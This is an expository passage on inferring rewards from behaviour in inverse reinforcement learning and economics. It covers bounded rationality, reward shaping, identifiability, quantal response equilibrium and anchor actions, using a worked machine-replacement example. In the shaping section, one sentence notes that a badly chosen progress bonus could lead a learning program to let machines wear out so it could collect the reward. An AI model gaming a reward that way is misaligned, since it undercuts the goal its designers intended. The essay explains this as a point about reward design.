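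Conlisk makes the same point about the claim that optimisation's successes justify its use. Gary Becker, who applied optimisation to almost every area of life, credited Michael Grossman's model with predicting how people's health relates to their economic circumstances. But Grossman had noted that variants of his model could rationalise any correlation between two variables. "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye", Conlisk writes. He adds that economists usually set their predictions too easy a test by comparing them with the hypothesis of no effect instead of with a rival theory.

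Models of bounded rationality can be strict enough to test. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, describe a model by Manzini and Mariotti in which a person first chooses a category, such as Mexican restaurants, and then picks the best option within it. Manzini and Mariotti proved that anyone who chooses this way satisfies a particular consistency condition. The condition is weaker than the one for a perfect optimiser, but people in an experiment can still violate it, which would show that the model is wrong.

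Discipline therefore comes from committing in advance to what evidence would count against a model. Researchers can do this with or without assuming optimality, but they have not made that commitment if they assume optimality and remain free to choose any reward function.

### A problem with one solution

Assuming optimality lets researchers derive one set of choice probabilities from each candidate reward function, because the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution. They can then compare those probabilities with the data.

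Without the assumption of optimality, researchers may be unable to infer a person's reward function from his actions alone. Suppose that a machine owner is a satisficer, who takes the first option he thinks of that is good enough, and that keeping and replacing a worn machine are both good enough. The same reward function can then lead him to either action. If he replaces 80% of worn machines, that may reflect only the order in which the options occur to him. To learn anything about his reward, a researcher would also need to know his threshold and his order of search.

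Conlisk objects that optimisation is not always the more tractable choice. Rules of thumb can be very simple, while optimal plans can be so complicated that macroeconomists often replace the whole population with one representative person.

This reply is good if the aim is prediction, but less helpful for inference, because many simple rules contain no reward. "Replace every engine at 200,000 miles" is easy to compute and might forecast well, but researchers can't infer from it what the person who follows it wants. For that, they need a model in which different wants would lead to different behaviour. Optimisation is the simplest such model, which may best explain its popularity in both fields.

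Still, researchers' ability to solve a problem is no evidence that the people they study have solved it. Rust needed a computer to solve his model, and some problems are too hard even for computers. Conlisk cites Herbert Simon's observation that chess is beyond exact computation, even though it has only 64 squares and six kinds of pieces. Simon concluded that the same is probably true of almost any real-world problem.

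### More unknowns than observations

Even when researchers assume optimal behavior, they have too little data to determine rewards. In the machine example, unlimited observation yields only two independent numbers, the share of good machines the owner keeps (90%) and the share of worn ones the owner replaces (80%). The other two percentages follow from these. The owner's choices depend on many more than two unknown quantities.

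| Unknown | How many |
|---|---|
| Reward for each action in each state | 4 |
| Belief about the next state, for each action in each state | 4 |
| Discount factor | 1 |
| Total | 9 |

There are four beliefs and not eight because the next state is either good or worn, so the probability of one determines the probability of the other. In general, with n states and m actions, there are nm rewards, nm(n − 1) beliefs and one discount factor, which add up to n²m + 1 unknowns. The data supply n(m − 1) probabilities. With Rust's 90 mileage brackets and two actions, that would be 16,201 unknowns and 90 observed probabilities. (Rawat and Rust give a different formula, which comes to 11 for the machine. It includes both probabilities in each pair of beliefs and leaves out one reward per state.)

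Researchers add assumptions because the model has more unknowns than observations. They usually assume that the owner's beliefs are correct, which removes four unknowns because the true transition probabilities are observable. They also choose a discount factor, which removes another. This still leaves four unknown rewards and only two observations, so they have to restrict the rewards as well.

The count so far assumes that the planner, the rule that turns the owner's rewards into choices, is the softmax with a known noise scale. Suppose the owner may also have a habit of keeping machines, which makes keeping seem better to him than it is by some amount b. This adds a tenth unknown. If b is 0, the 90% figure means that keeping a good machine is better than replacing it by 2.20. If b is 3, keeping is worse by 0.80, and the owner usually keeps good machines against his own interests. Both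 values fit the data perfectly. If a researcher leaves the whole planner open, instead of one number within it, there are infinitely many possibilities, and there is a theorem that behaviour alone cannot then separate the planner from the reward.

This is a strong reason to assume some particular planner, but not specifically the optimal one, because setting b to 1.5 would remove exactly as many unknowns as setting it to 0. Researchers favor 0 because they can agree on it without choosing among possible errors when they don't know how someone errs. That makes it a convenient convention, but whether it leads to roughly the right reward depends on how large the person's errors are.

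### When the rules of the game change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their decision rules when the policy changes. Rawat and Rust cite this argument, known as the Lucas critique, as part of the rationale for structural estimation. If preferences stay the same when policy changes, economists can estimate the preferences and use them to work out the new decision rule.

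The machine example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a good machine costs the owner nothing to run, a worn one costs 3.58 per period, and replacing either costs 4.07. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1, an optimal owner would keep 90% of good machines and replace 80% of worn ones, exactly as observed. Now the government offers to pay half the cost of replacement. If the offer is permanent, the owner keeps 72% of good machines. If it lasts only one period, he keeps 54%, because he wants to replace more of them before the price goes back up.

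The owner pays the same price today whether the subsidy is temporary or permanent. An economist who measured the response to a temporary subsidy and assumed that a permanent one would have the same effect would predict a drop of 36 percentage points instead of 18, and could not find the mistake by looking at a table of past frequencies.

However, the calculation relies on the owner looking ahead. An owner who considers only the current period would produce the same original frequencies if replacement cost him 2.20. The length of the subsidy makes no difference to him.

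| Share of good machines kept | Full price | Half price permanently | Half price for one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who looks ahead | 90% | 72% | 54% |
| Owner who ignores the future | 90% | 75% | 75% |

Lucas's argument is therefore a good reason to model how behaviour depends on circumstances, but it doesn't show that people respond optimally. If the owner ignores the future, a model that assumes foresight will badly mispredict his response to a temporary subsidy. It would predict his response to a permanent subsidy well, because the predictions with and without foresight are only three points apart in that case. A successful forecast of the permanent subsidy's effect would thus be weak evidence of foresight.

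Preferences may not stay the same either. In Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, students' preferences depended on which item they already had. A policy that changes what people own may therefore also change the reward function that the economist assumed would stay fixed.

### Watching experts

IRL researchers can often choose whom to observe, so if they want a program to drive well, they record good drivers. Ng and Russell posed the problem in terms of an optimal policy, and Rawat and Rust still describe the goal of both fields as finding the reward that governs the behaviour of rational "experts".

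This is one of the better justifications, because people usually become experts under conditions that make learning effective. A driver who has made the same turn thousands of times, and finds out immediately when it goes wrong, is much more like the billiards expert than the young person planning for retirement. But the justification covers only the task the person is expert at. Researchers also apply IRL to ordinary travellers, as in the work on Google Maps, and many of these travellers presumably drive through places they do not know well.

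Practice does not eliminate experts' mistakes or guarantee that the remaining ones are random. The professional tennis servers whom Anderson and colleagues studied seem to make mistakes because their beliefs are slightly distorted. An expert's good decision can also look like a mistake because, as Ziebart and colleagues observed in 2010, the features a researcher records inevitably leave out some of what the expert cared about. For example, a driver who slows down for a child on the pavement will seem to be driving badly if the data include only speed and lane position.

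### The regress problem

Resource rationality is a compromise that keeps optimisation but counts the effort of thinking. However, working out how much to think also takes effort. Conlisk calls the original problem P and the problem that includes the effort of solving it F(P). Including the effort of solving F(P) gives F(F(P)), and so on without end.

Suppose someone is deciding how much to save for retirement. A rule of thumb would leave her 800 dollars worse off than the best plan. Each hour of thought halves the remaining loss, and an hour of her time is worth 80 dollars. The first three hours save her 400, 200 and 100 dollars. A fourth would save only 50, so she should stop after three and accept a loss of 100 dollars. This is the solution to F(P). But to find it she had to know that the rule of thumb would cost her 800 dollars, and she could hardly know that without knowing the best plan.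 If she has to estimate that loss, she must also decide how long to spend on the estimate.

Conlisk found that economists seldom mentioned this regress problem, and that only three papers discussed it in any detail. He thinks it is sensible to ask what the best decision is (P) and how much effort a person should put into approximating it (F(P)). He proposes to stop there, because asking how much effort to put into choosing that level of effort seems to him too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour.

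Conlisk acknowledges a weakness in this proposal. If people cannot solve P, it is unclear why they could solve F(P), which is often harder. They might learn the right amount of effort from experience, but only if they face a series of problems that all call for the same amount and they eventually settle on it. He concludes that a researcher may have to defend F(P) as an expedient compromise, although it is still a big improvement on ignoring the effort that thinking takes.

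Philosophers have the same problem when they ask what it is rational for a limited person to do. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, rejects two popular solutions. The first, satisficing, does not stop the regress, because people often have to deliberate about what counts as good enough and which options to look at first. The second is to prove that the series of ever more complicated problems converges to a limit, and to say that people should solve the problem at that limit. But the series typically takes an uncountable number of steps to get there, so it is hard to believe that anyone with limited abilities faces such a problem.

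Thorstad's own solution is to assess each level separately. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. Both their answer and the reasoning behind it are irrational. But it may have been rational for them not to check their reasoning, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort. On this view, nobody has to solve all the levels together. People face only the levels at which they can deliberate, which may be just the first few, and each poses an ordinary problem with its own solution.

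This is a theory of what is rational, so it cannot establish how people actually choose, but it helps show what different methods assume. A researcher who infers that the commuter likes her slow route assumes that she chose the route optimally. One who infers that she finds planning tiresome assumes only that her decision not to plan was optimal.

The regress also doesn't justify returning to unbounded rationality, which avoids it only by assuming that thinking takes no time or effort. Every model has to stop somewhere, and stopping at P needs a justification just as stopping at F(P) does.

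### "Can't we get the same thing with a standard model?"

Economists who propose a model of bounded rationality often face the objection that a new theory seems unnecessary, because a standard model could explain the same behaviour as that of a perfectly rational agent with suitable preferences or information.

Conlisk describes a famous example, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they know the number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they will never cooperate, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Real players often do cooperate. Kreps and colleagues (1982) showed that perfectly rational players might cooperate too, provided that one of them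 thinks the other might not be perfectly rational. Conlisk calls this explanation clever but wonders whether it is strained, since the simpler explanation is that the players are boundedly rational.

In *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, Spiegler (2011) argues that those who offer such rationalisations as refutations should bear a greater burden of proof. His test case is his own model of a market with boundedly rational consumers. He shows that even when a standard model initially seems to reproduce the results, it tends to bring "extra baggage", further assumptions that the original problem does not warrant.

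If the commuter enjoys the slow route, she should be willing to give up something to keep it open, and she should be worse off if it closes. Neither follows if she takes it only because she never worked out the alternative. Both explanations fit her past journeys, but they have different implications for most other questions about her.

The objection is more persuasive when the standard model needs no such additions. Hidden tastes and costly attention can imply exactly the same choice probabilities for a fixed set of options, so someone who only wants to predict choices from that set has no reason to prefer costly attention. Researchers who add a cost of thinking should also have to justify it, because a cost that hasn't been measured can be an unnecessary assumption too.

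### Custom and the state of research

Researchers keep the assumption partly for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Conlisk's list includes the claim that economics is, by definition, the study of optimising behaviour. He answers that economics is more commonly defined as the study of scarcity, and that the ability to reason is scarce.

He also imagines a different history, in which economic theory began with perfect information and imperfect rationality. Economists would then have explained away ignorance as poor reasoning, and supervisors and referees would have corrected anyone who assumed that information was imperfect. Economists would have defended this practice with their own "as if" argument: nobody is fully informed, but people know their own situations well enough to act as though they were. The familiar arguments fit this imaginary history easily, which suggests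 that some of their force comes from custom.

Researchers who want to abandon unbounded rationality also have no single alternative to adopt. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues distinguish three programmes. One keeps utility maximisation but changes the utility function, another replaces maximisation with simple rules suited to particular environments, and a third derives testable consistency conditions from such rules. Followers of each have criticised the others. As of 2014, no theory from these programmes had displaced rational choice as the standard theory in economics courses. A shared assumption, even a false one, makes it easier for researchers to compare and build on each other's results.

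The philosopher and economist Don Ross offers a more substantial explanation, which Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues summarise. He accepts that nothing is or could be a perfectly rational agent, but argues that economic theory is mainly about markets rather than individual decisions. In his view, the limits that matter in a market usually come from its institutions and the available information, not from traders' psychology.

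The evidence on whether individual mistakes affect markets is mixed. Conlisk cites simulations by Gode and Sunder (1993) in which computer traders that bid at random within their budgets produced almost perfectly efficient markets. He also cites Akerlof and Yellen (1985), who showed that mistakes that cause each person only a small loss can have large effects on a market. Either way, Ross's argument offers little support for inferring a person's reward function from their choices, because that inference concerns one person rather than a market.

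Economists have become more open to alternatives. Even Becker conceded in his 1993 Nobel lecture that his work "may have sometimes assumed too much rationality". The methods for inferring rewards have changed less, and work on boundedly rational agents was still scarce as of Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey. One exception is a method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) that tests whether choices are consistent with costly attention and recovers both the reward and the cost of acquiring information. They applied it to comments on YouTube.

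Recent "model-free" methods of IRL have made the assumption easier to overlook. They learn directly from recorded transitions, so the researcher never has to write down what the agent believes will follow from each action. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume that the agent's beliefs are correct.

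## Rewards that fit any behaviour

The charge that inferred rewards are empty rests on a short argument:

1. Every policy is optimal for some reward function.
2. So the hypothesis that an agent is optimal rules out no behaviour.
3. So a reward function inferred under that hypothesis carries no information about what the agent wants.

A theorem implies that assuming an agent is optimal rules out no behaviour if researchers put no restrictions on rewards and observe the agent in only one environment. The inferred reward is uninformative, however, only if researchers also leave open how the agent's errors or hidden tastes are distributed.

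### Three ways to rationalise anything

To rationalise behaviour is to find a reward function under which it is optimal. The quickest way to do this is to give every action the same reward. If a machine's owner gets 1 per period whatever he does, then at a discount factor of 0.9 every policy is worth 10, so every policy is optimal, including replacing machines at random. A reward of zero everywhere also works, and The Gradient calls such solutions "just silly". The same problem arises with shopping data. Chambers and Echenique (2022), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, note that without some structure on utility, a constant utility rationalises any data.

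A constant reward permits the observed behaviour but gives the agent no reason to prefer it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention a reward that does, for agents who always take the same action in a given state. It assigns a positive value, say 1, to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. An owner who always replaces good machines and always keeps worn ones would earn 1 for those two actions and 0 for any others. He would collect 1 in every period, the maximum possible, and any departure would lose him 1 that he could never make up, so his wasteful policy would be the only optimal one. The same construction works for any set of states, actions and transition probabilities.

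Neither trick works under the softmax rule. At a noise scale of 1, a constant reward implies that the owner keeps half of all machines, good or worn. A reward of 1 for his usual action and 0 for the other implies that he takes the usual one 73% of the time. The owner in the running example keeps 90% of good machines and replaces 80% of worn ones, so neither reward fits. But another one fits perfectly, namely the logarithm of the observed probabilities:

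r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

In the machine example, this gives rewards of −0.11 (ln 0.9) for keeping a good machine, −2.30 (ln 0.1) for replacing a good one, −1.61 (ln 0.2) for keeping a worn one and −0.22 (ln 0.8) for replacing a worn one.

To check the fit, suppose that both states have a value of zero. Future value then adds nothing to the rewards, so Q(s, a) = log π(a | s). The soft value of a good machine is log(0.9 + 0.1) = log 1 = 0, and the soft value of a worn one is log(0.2 + 0.8) = 0. These match the assumed values, and the soft Bellman equation has no other solution. Applying the softmax rule to these Q-values gives the original probabilities.

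The reward σ log π, where σ is the noise scale and π is the policy, fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator".

The discount factor makes no difference here because it always multiplies a value of zero. An owner with this reward behaves the same way whether he plans decades ahead or ignores the future. The reward just restates the table of frequencies, and treats him as wanting more whatever he does more often.

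### Potential-based shaping

The logarithmic reward belongs to a large family of rewards that all imply the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described this family in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying how trainers can add rewards for progress. These additions often help programs learn faster, but badly chosen ones can change what the programs learn to do. For example, if a trainer gave an extra reward for each worn machine replaced, a program might let machines wear out so it could collect the reward.

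Ng and his co-authors found additions that avoid this. The trainer chooses any function h that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average potential of the next state after action a. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

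To see why the policy stays the same, let Q and V be the values under the original reward, and guess that the new value of each state is V(s) − h(s). The new value of taking action a is then

r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The terms in h(s′) cancel, so the value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, h(s). The softmax rule depends only on differences between these values, so the probabilities do not change. The log-sum also falls by h(s), which confirms the guess. The same proof works for a perfect optimiser, with the maximum in place of the log-sum.

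Suppose that a good machine has a potential of 10, a worn one has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Replacing a worn machine now earns a bonus of 9, which is the potential of 10 discounted by one period. If the owner keeps the new machine next period, it becomes worn and he pays a charge of 10, which is worth 9 today. If he instead replaces it every period, he pays 1 per period from then on, which is also worth 9 today. The later charges cancel the bonus whatever he does.

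The table compares the owner's costs from the subsidy example in the previous section with two other rewards that imply exactly the same choices.

| Action | Costs only | Costs plus shaping | Logarithm of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | 0 | −10.00 | −0.11 |
| Replace a good machine | −4.07 | −5.07 | −2.30 |
| Keep a worn machine | −3.58 | −3.58 | −1.61 |
| Replace a worn machine | −4.07 | 4.93 | −0.22 |

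Read literally, these rewards describe people with very different preferences. The owner in the middle column enjoys replacing worn machines and hates keeping good ones. He still keeps good ones 90% of the time, because they have to wear out before he can enjoy replacing them.

The logarithmic reward is also a shaped version of the costs. Under the costs, a good machine has a value of −17.66 and a worn one a value of −19.74. Using these values as the potentials produces the last column. This choice of potential makes every new value zero, which *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes on the technique, calls a "remarkable feature". The immediate reward then includes all the consequences of an action, so the discount factor no longer matters.

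Wiewiora (2011) proved that a program that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives none but starts with estimates of Q based on the same potential. A potential therefore works like advance information about which states are worth reaching. An inferred reward can mix this information with what the agent wants, and behaviour in one environment is not enough to tell the two apart.

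### How large the family is

Under the softmax rule, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity if the transition probabilities, discount factor and noise scale are known. Cao and colleagues proved that a reward fits a policy exactly if it has the form

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − β E[v(s′)]

for some function v, which can be any function of the state and turns out to be the agent's value function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones, with an exception for events that have no chance of happening under the policy.

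The machine has four rewards but only two independent frequencies, so two numbers, v(good) and v(worn), remain free. In general, one number remains free for each state. Rust's 90 mileage brackets would have left 90 free numbers if he had not restricted costs.

Part of this freedom is harmless, since raising v(good) and v(worn) by the same amount adds a constant to every reward and doesn't change what the owner would do. But the difference between v(good) and v(worn) matters, because it determines how much of the appeal of replacing a worn machine comes from the replacement itself and how much from having a good machine afterwards.

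Behaviour leaves the reward more ambiguous when the agent is a perfect optimiser than when it follows the softmax rule. Suppose an owner never replaces good machines. If replacing one became slightly less attractive, he would still never do it, so his behaviour puts only an upper limit on the reward for replacing one. Under the softmax rule, the same change would make replacement rarer. Ng and his co-authors showed that shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the reward certain to preserve optimal policies when nothing more is known about the decision problem. In a particular problem, other changes may preserve them too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set.

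### What optimality rules out

These constructions show that if the owner's reward could be anything, no table of frequencies can count against the hypothesis that he is optimal. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that he is. If he had kept 37% of good machines and replaced 4% of worn ones, using the logarithms of those frequencies as rewards would have fitted his behaviour just as well.

The softmax model excludes a few behaviours. It gives every action some chance, so it could not describe an owner who would never replace a good machine, although no finite record could prove that he never would. It also implies that, once the state is known, the owner's last choice does not help predict his next one. An owner who replaced every tenth good machine would violate this while still keeping 90% of them. This pattern would count against the assumption of fresh shocks, which Rust tested separately,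 but not against optimality, because even this owner's choices would be optimal under a constant reward.

Researchers can refute optimality once they restrict the reward. Chambers and Echenique require that people prefer more of everything to less. Suppose that apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper buys three apples and one pear for 7. The prices then swap, and she buys one apple and three pears, again for 7. Each time, the other basket would have cost her only 5. When she bought mostly apples, she could have bought the pear basket and spent the remaining 2 on more fruit, so she must prefer the apple basket to the pear basket. By the same reasoning, her later purchase shows that she prefers the pear basket to the apple basket. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit is consistent with both purchases, so the hypothesis that she maximises such a function is false.

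Critics are right that, without such restrictions, assuming optimality rules out no behaviour in a single environment, but they draw the wrong conclusion about the inferred reward.

### Unfalsifiable is not uninformative

Suppose someone puts a parcel of unknown weight on a scale. No reading could show that the scale is inaccurate, because an accurate scale would give that reading for some weight. Someone who assumes the scale is accurate can still infer from a reading of 7 kilograms that the parcel weighs 7 kilograms. If the scale is faulty, that conclusion is wrong, and the reading alone would not reveal the error.

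Every behaviour has some reward that fits it, so optimality is unfalsifiable. The inferred reward would be uninformative only if every reward fitted every behaviour, which is a much stronger condition. That condition fails under the softmax rule with a known noise scale, because each reward function leads to exactly one policy and most rewards therefore conflict with the policy that researchers observe.

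The rewards that fit the machine owner's behaviour form a plane in a four-dimensional space. Four rewards picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of lying on that plane. His behaviour rules out, for example, the hypothesis that neither the reward for keeping a machine nor the reward for replacing it depends on whether the machine is good or worn. He would then treat good and worn machines alike, but he keeps 90% of the good ones and only 20% of the worn ones.

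The data determine one quantity exactly. In each column of the table above, the rewards for the owner's usual actions (keeping a good machine and replacing a worn one) total 3.58 more than the rewards for his unusual actions (replacing a good machine and keeping a worn one). This difference is the logarithm of (0.9 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.2), or ln 36.

To see why, suppose he has one good machine and one worn one. If he takes the usual action with each, the good machine wears out and he replaces the worn one, so he has one of each next period. He also ends up with one of each if he takes the unusual action with both. The future is the same either way, so the comparison depends only on immediate rewards. This is true for any potential and any discount factor. Every constant reward fails this test because it gives a difference of zero.

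The inference is weaker for a perfect optimiser, but it still rules out many reward functions. Suppose the owner always keeps good machines and always replaces worn ones. If a researcher drew the four rewards independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution, this policy would be optimal for only about 30% of the draws at a discount factor of 0.9.

Anyone who only wants to predict the same owner's choices under the same conditions can use the table of frequencies and ignore the reward, which adds nothing for that purpose. The inference does add restrictions on what the owner wants, but these depend on the assumption that he is optimal. They may also not be enough to predict his behaviour under new conditions, because rewards that imply the same choices under the old conditions can imply different choices under new ones.

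### When researchers can choose the errors

The inferences about the owner assumed that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with a scale of 1. Economists discovered how much depends on such an assumption when they applied models of noisy choice to games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do.

In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE). It adds a random shock to a player's expected payoff from each action, and the player takes the action with the highest total. Players also correctly anticipate how often the others take each action. The shocks can stand for mistakes or for tastes that the model leaves out. QRE fitted many experiments in which people departed from the standard prediction, Nash equilibrium, where each player responds optimally to the others. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) recommended that QRE replace Nash equilibrium as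 the usual benchmark.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked what this good fit shows. Experimenters set the payoffs, so researchers fitting a QRE cannot choose a reward to match the behaviour, but they can choose the distribution of the shocks. Haile and colleagues studied normal-form games, in which each player makes a single choice without seeing the others' choices. They proved that for any such game with finitely many actions, and any behaviour that gives each action some chance, there are shocks that make the behaviour a QRE. This holds even if the shocks must average zero and be either independent or identically distributed across actions, but not if they must be both.

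A two-action example illustrates their construction. Suppose that, given what the other players do, action A is worth 1 on average and action B is worth 2, but a player takes A 90% of the time. Let the shock to A be +1.5 with a probability of 90% and −13.5 with a probability of 10%, which averages zero. Let the shock to B be +0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. When A's shock is positive, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth at most 2.4, so the player takes A. When A's shock is negative, A is worth −12.5 and B is worth at least 1.6, so the player takes B. The player therefore takes A, the action that is worth less on average, 90% of the time, and every choice is optimal under the theory.

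Other cases work similarly. The favourable shock to the worse action must be slightly larger than the difference in payoffs and occur as often as the player takes that action. The unfavourable shock is then just large enough to make the average shock zero. Since the experimenters know how often the other players take each action, they can calculate each player's expected payoffs and construct that player's shocks in the same way.

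If the two shocks must instead have the same distribution, they can depend on each other. Let B's shock be equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and let A's shock be B's shock plus 2, minus 20 whenever that sum exceeds 10. A's shock then has the same distribution as B's, but 90% of the time it is 2 higher, which more than makes up for the difference in payoffs.

This theorem is the counterpart of the results about rewards, because it shows that shocks can be chosen to fit any behaviour when the payoffs are fixed. Haile and colleagues cite Berry (1994), who showed that for any given distribution of shocks, payoffs can be chosen to produce any desired choice probabilities.

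If researchers know neither the payoffs nor the shocks, any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour, so the inferred reward is uninformative. Haile and colleagues conclude that, in a single game, "the data contain no information whatsoever about underlying payoffs". They add that, in general, neither falsifiability nor identifiability implies the other.

They also note that their result covers a single person choosing alone. Suppose that the machine's owner ignores the future, and that a researcher knows only that the owner's shocks average zero and are independent across actions. The table of frequencies is then compatible with any four rewards. The owner could keep 90% of good machines even though keeping them is worse for him on average, if a small favourable shock makes up the difference nine times out of ten.

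### Restricting the errors

Haile and colleagues wanted researchers to say which additional assumptions their tests of QRE rely on. They did not intend their theorem as a criticism of QRE itself. Researchers have usually assumed independent Gumbel shocks with a common scale, which can be very restrictive. A player with three actions has two independent choice probabilities, but the pairs that fit this version of QRE typically lie on a curve, so most pairs would refute it. In some games, however, this version excludes little more than much weaker assumptions would, so Haile and colleagues advise researchers to work out which outcomes their model allows before they treat a good fit as support for it.

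Researchers have also often estimated a new noise scale for each version of an experiment, which gives the model more freedom to fit the data. Capra and colleagues (1999) explained behaviour across versions of one game with a single distribution of shocks, but Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the different games they studied.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded to an earlier draft of the theorem. They accepted it, but argued that shocks tailored to make people prefer worse actions are not economically sensible. Instead of choosing a particular distribution, they proposed four conditions on how choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs:

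- Interiority: every action has some chance.
- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Responsiveness: an action becomes more likely if its own payoff rises and the other payoffs stay the same.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Monotonicity rules out the player who takes A 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues use a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, to show how much the conditions exclude. The row player chooses up or down, and the column player chooses left or right. The row player gets 9 for up and left, 1 for down and right, and −1 otherwise. The column player gets 1 when the row player gets −1, and −1 otherwise.

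Monotonicity requires each player to choose the action with the higher expected payoff more often. For the row player, that action is up if the column player chooses left more than one time in six. For the column player, it is left only if the row player chooses up less than half the time. Both players can meet the requirement only if the row player chooses up at least half the time and the column player chooses left between a sixth and a half of the time. This region contains 16.7% of all possible pairs of frequencies, so observing a pair in the other 83.3% would refute the theory.

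The conditions also imply that the row player will choose up more often if the payoff of 9 increases. Nash equilibrium implies no change, because the row player has to keep the column player indifferent between left and right. In laboratory experiments, row players do choose up more often, as regular QRE predicts.

Haile and colleagues replied that this prediction needs a further assumption. The prediction compares behaviour under different payoffs, so it does not follow from a theory of random shocks if the distribution of the shocks can change with the payoffs. Monotonicity doesn't hold for all plausible shocks either. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options that pay 1, 2 and 3 on average. If the payoff of the worst option varies widely and the other two hardly vary, people will choose the worst option far more often than the middle one, because only the worst has a real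 chance of beating the best. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

Monotonicity alone gives some information about the machine owner's rewards. He usually keeps good machines and replaces worn ones, so keeping must have the higher Q for a good machine and replacing must have the higher Q for a worn one. Adding the two comparisons cancels the future values, as before, so his usual actions must earn more immediate reward in total than his unusual ones. The softmax rule puts the difference at 3.58, whereas monotonicity shows only that it is positive. Even this conclusion depends on the assumption that people choose actions with higher Q more often, which the commuter who takes the slower route every morning violates.

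## Assumptions that give an inferred reward content

Researchers restrict rewards to select one of the many that fit a person's behaviour, and to make some behaviour incompatible with the model, so that observing it would refute the claim that the person optimises. A restriction can achieve the first purpose without contributing to the second.

The machine has four rewards, and its owner's behaviour gives two independent frequencies. If a researcher fixes two of the rewards or ties them to the others, the two frequencies determine the remaining two. Economists call such a model exactly identified. It gives each reward a definite value and fits any table of frequencies perfectly. With one more restriction, the model becomes over-identified, meaning it has fewer unknowns than frequencies, so it cannot fit some tables.

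### Definite numbers from any table

Suppose the reward is 0 for keeping a worn machine, k for keeping a good one, and c for replacing either. Under the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1, the logarithm of an action's probability is its Q-value minus the state's value V. Three steps then give the unknowns c and k.

1. Replacing has the same Q in both states, because it pays c and leads to a good machine either way. The owner can therefore replace 80% of worn machines and 10% of good ones only if the two states differ in value: V(good) − V(worn) = ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = ln 8, or 2.08.
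2. With a worn machine, the odds of replacing are 4 to 1, so ln 4 = c + 0.9 × ln 8. This gives c = ln 4 − 0.9 ln 8, or −0.49.
3. With a good machine, the odds of keeping are 9 to 1, so ln 9 = k − c − 0.9 × ln 8. This gives k = ln 9 + ln 4 = ln 36, or 3.58.

These are the costs from the subsidy example with 3.58 added to each, which does not change the owner's behavior. That example therefore relied on the same assumption about replacement.

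If an owner instead keeps 37% of good machines and replaces 4% of worn ones, the same steps give k = −3.71 and c = −0.70, again with a perfect fit. This owner apparently dislikes running good machines and would rather have worn ones, and nothing in the model makes that conclusion less acceptable than the earlier, sensible one.

The model could be tested against the data if the researcher added the weak, common-sense assumption that a good machine is at least as rewarding to run as a worn one. Then k could not be negative, and the model would fit only if the owner replaced worn machines at least as often as good ones, which excludes half of all possible pairs of frequencies. The assumption does not help to determine the reward, since the numbers were already unique.

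### A known reward for one action

The standard way to identify the reward exactly is to assume that the reward for one action, which economists call the anchor action, is known in every state. Hotz and Miller used the idea in 1993, and Magnac and Thesmar formalised it in 2002. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, restate their result. The anchor's reward and frequency determine the value of every state, and those values determine all the other rewards.

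van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved a more general version. It is enough to know some weighted average of the rewards in each state, with weights fixed in advance. An anchor action is the case where one action has all the weight. Another common choice makes the rewards in each state add up to zero.

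The machine shows how much depends on the choice. All three rows below fit the owner's behaviour perfectly.

| Assumption | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing pays the same in both states, and keeping a worn machine earns 0 | 3.58 | −0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Keeping earns 0 in both states | 0 | −0.84 | 0 | 2.74 |
| The two rewards in each state add up to 0 | 1.23 | −1.23 | −0.56 | 0.56 |

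In the first row, the owner accepts the cost of replacement to have a good machine. In the second row, he doesn't care which machine he runs but enjoys replacing worn ones.

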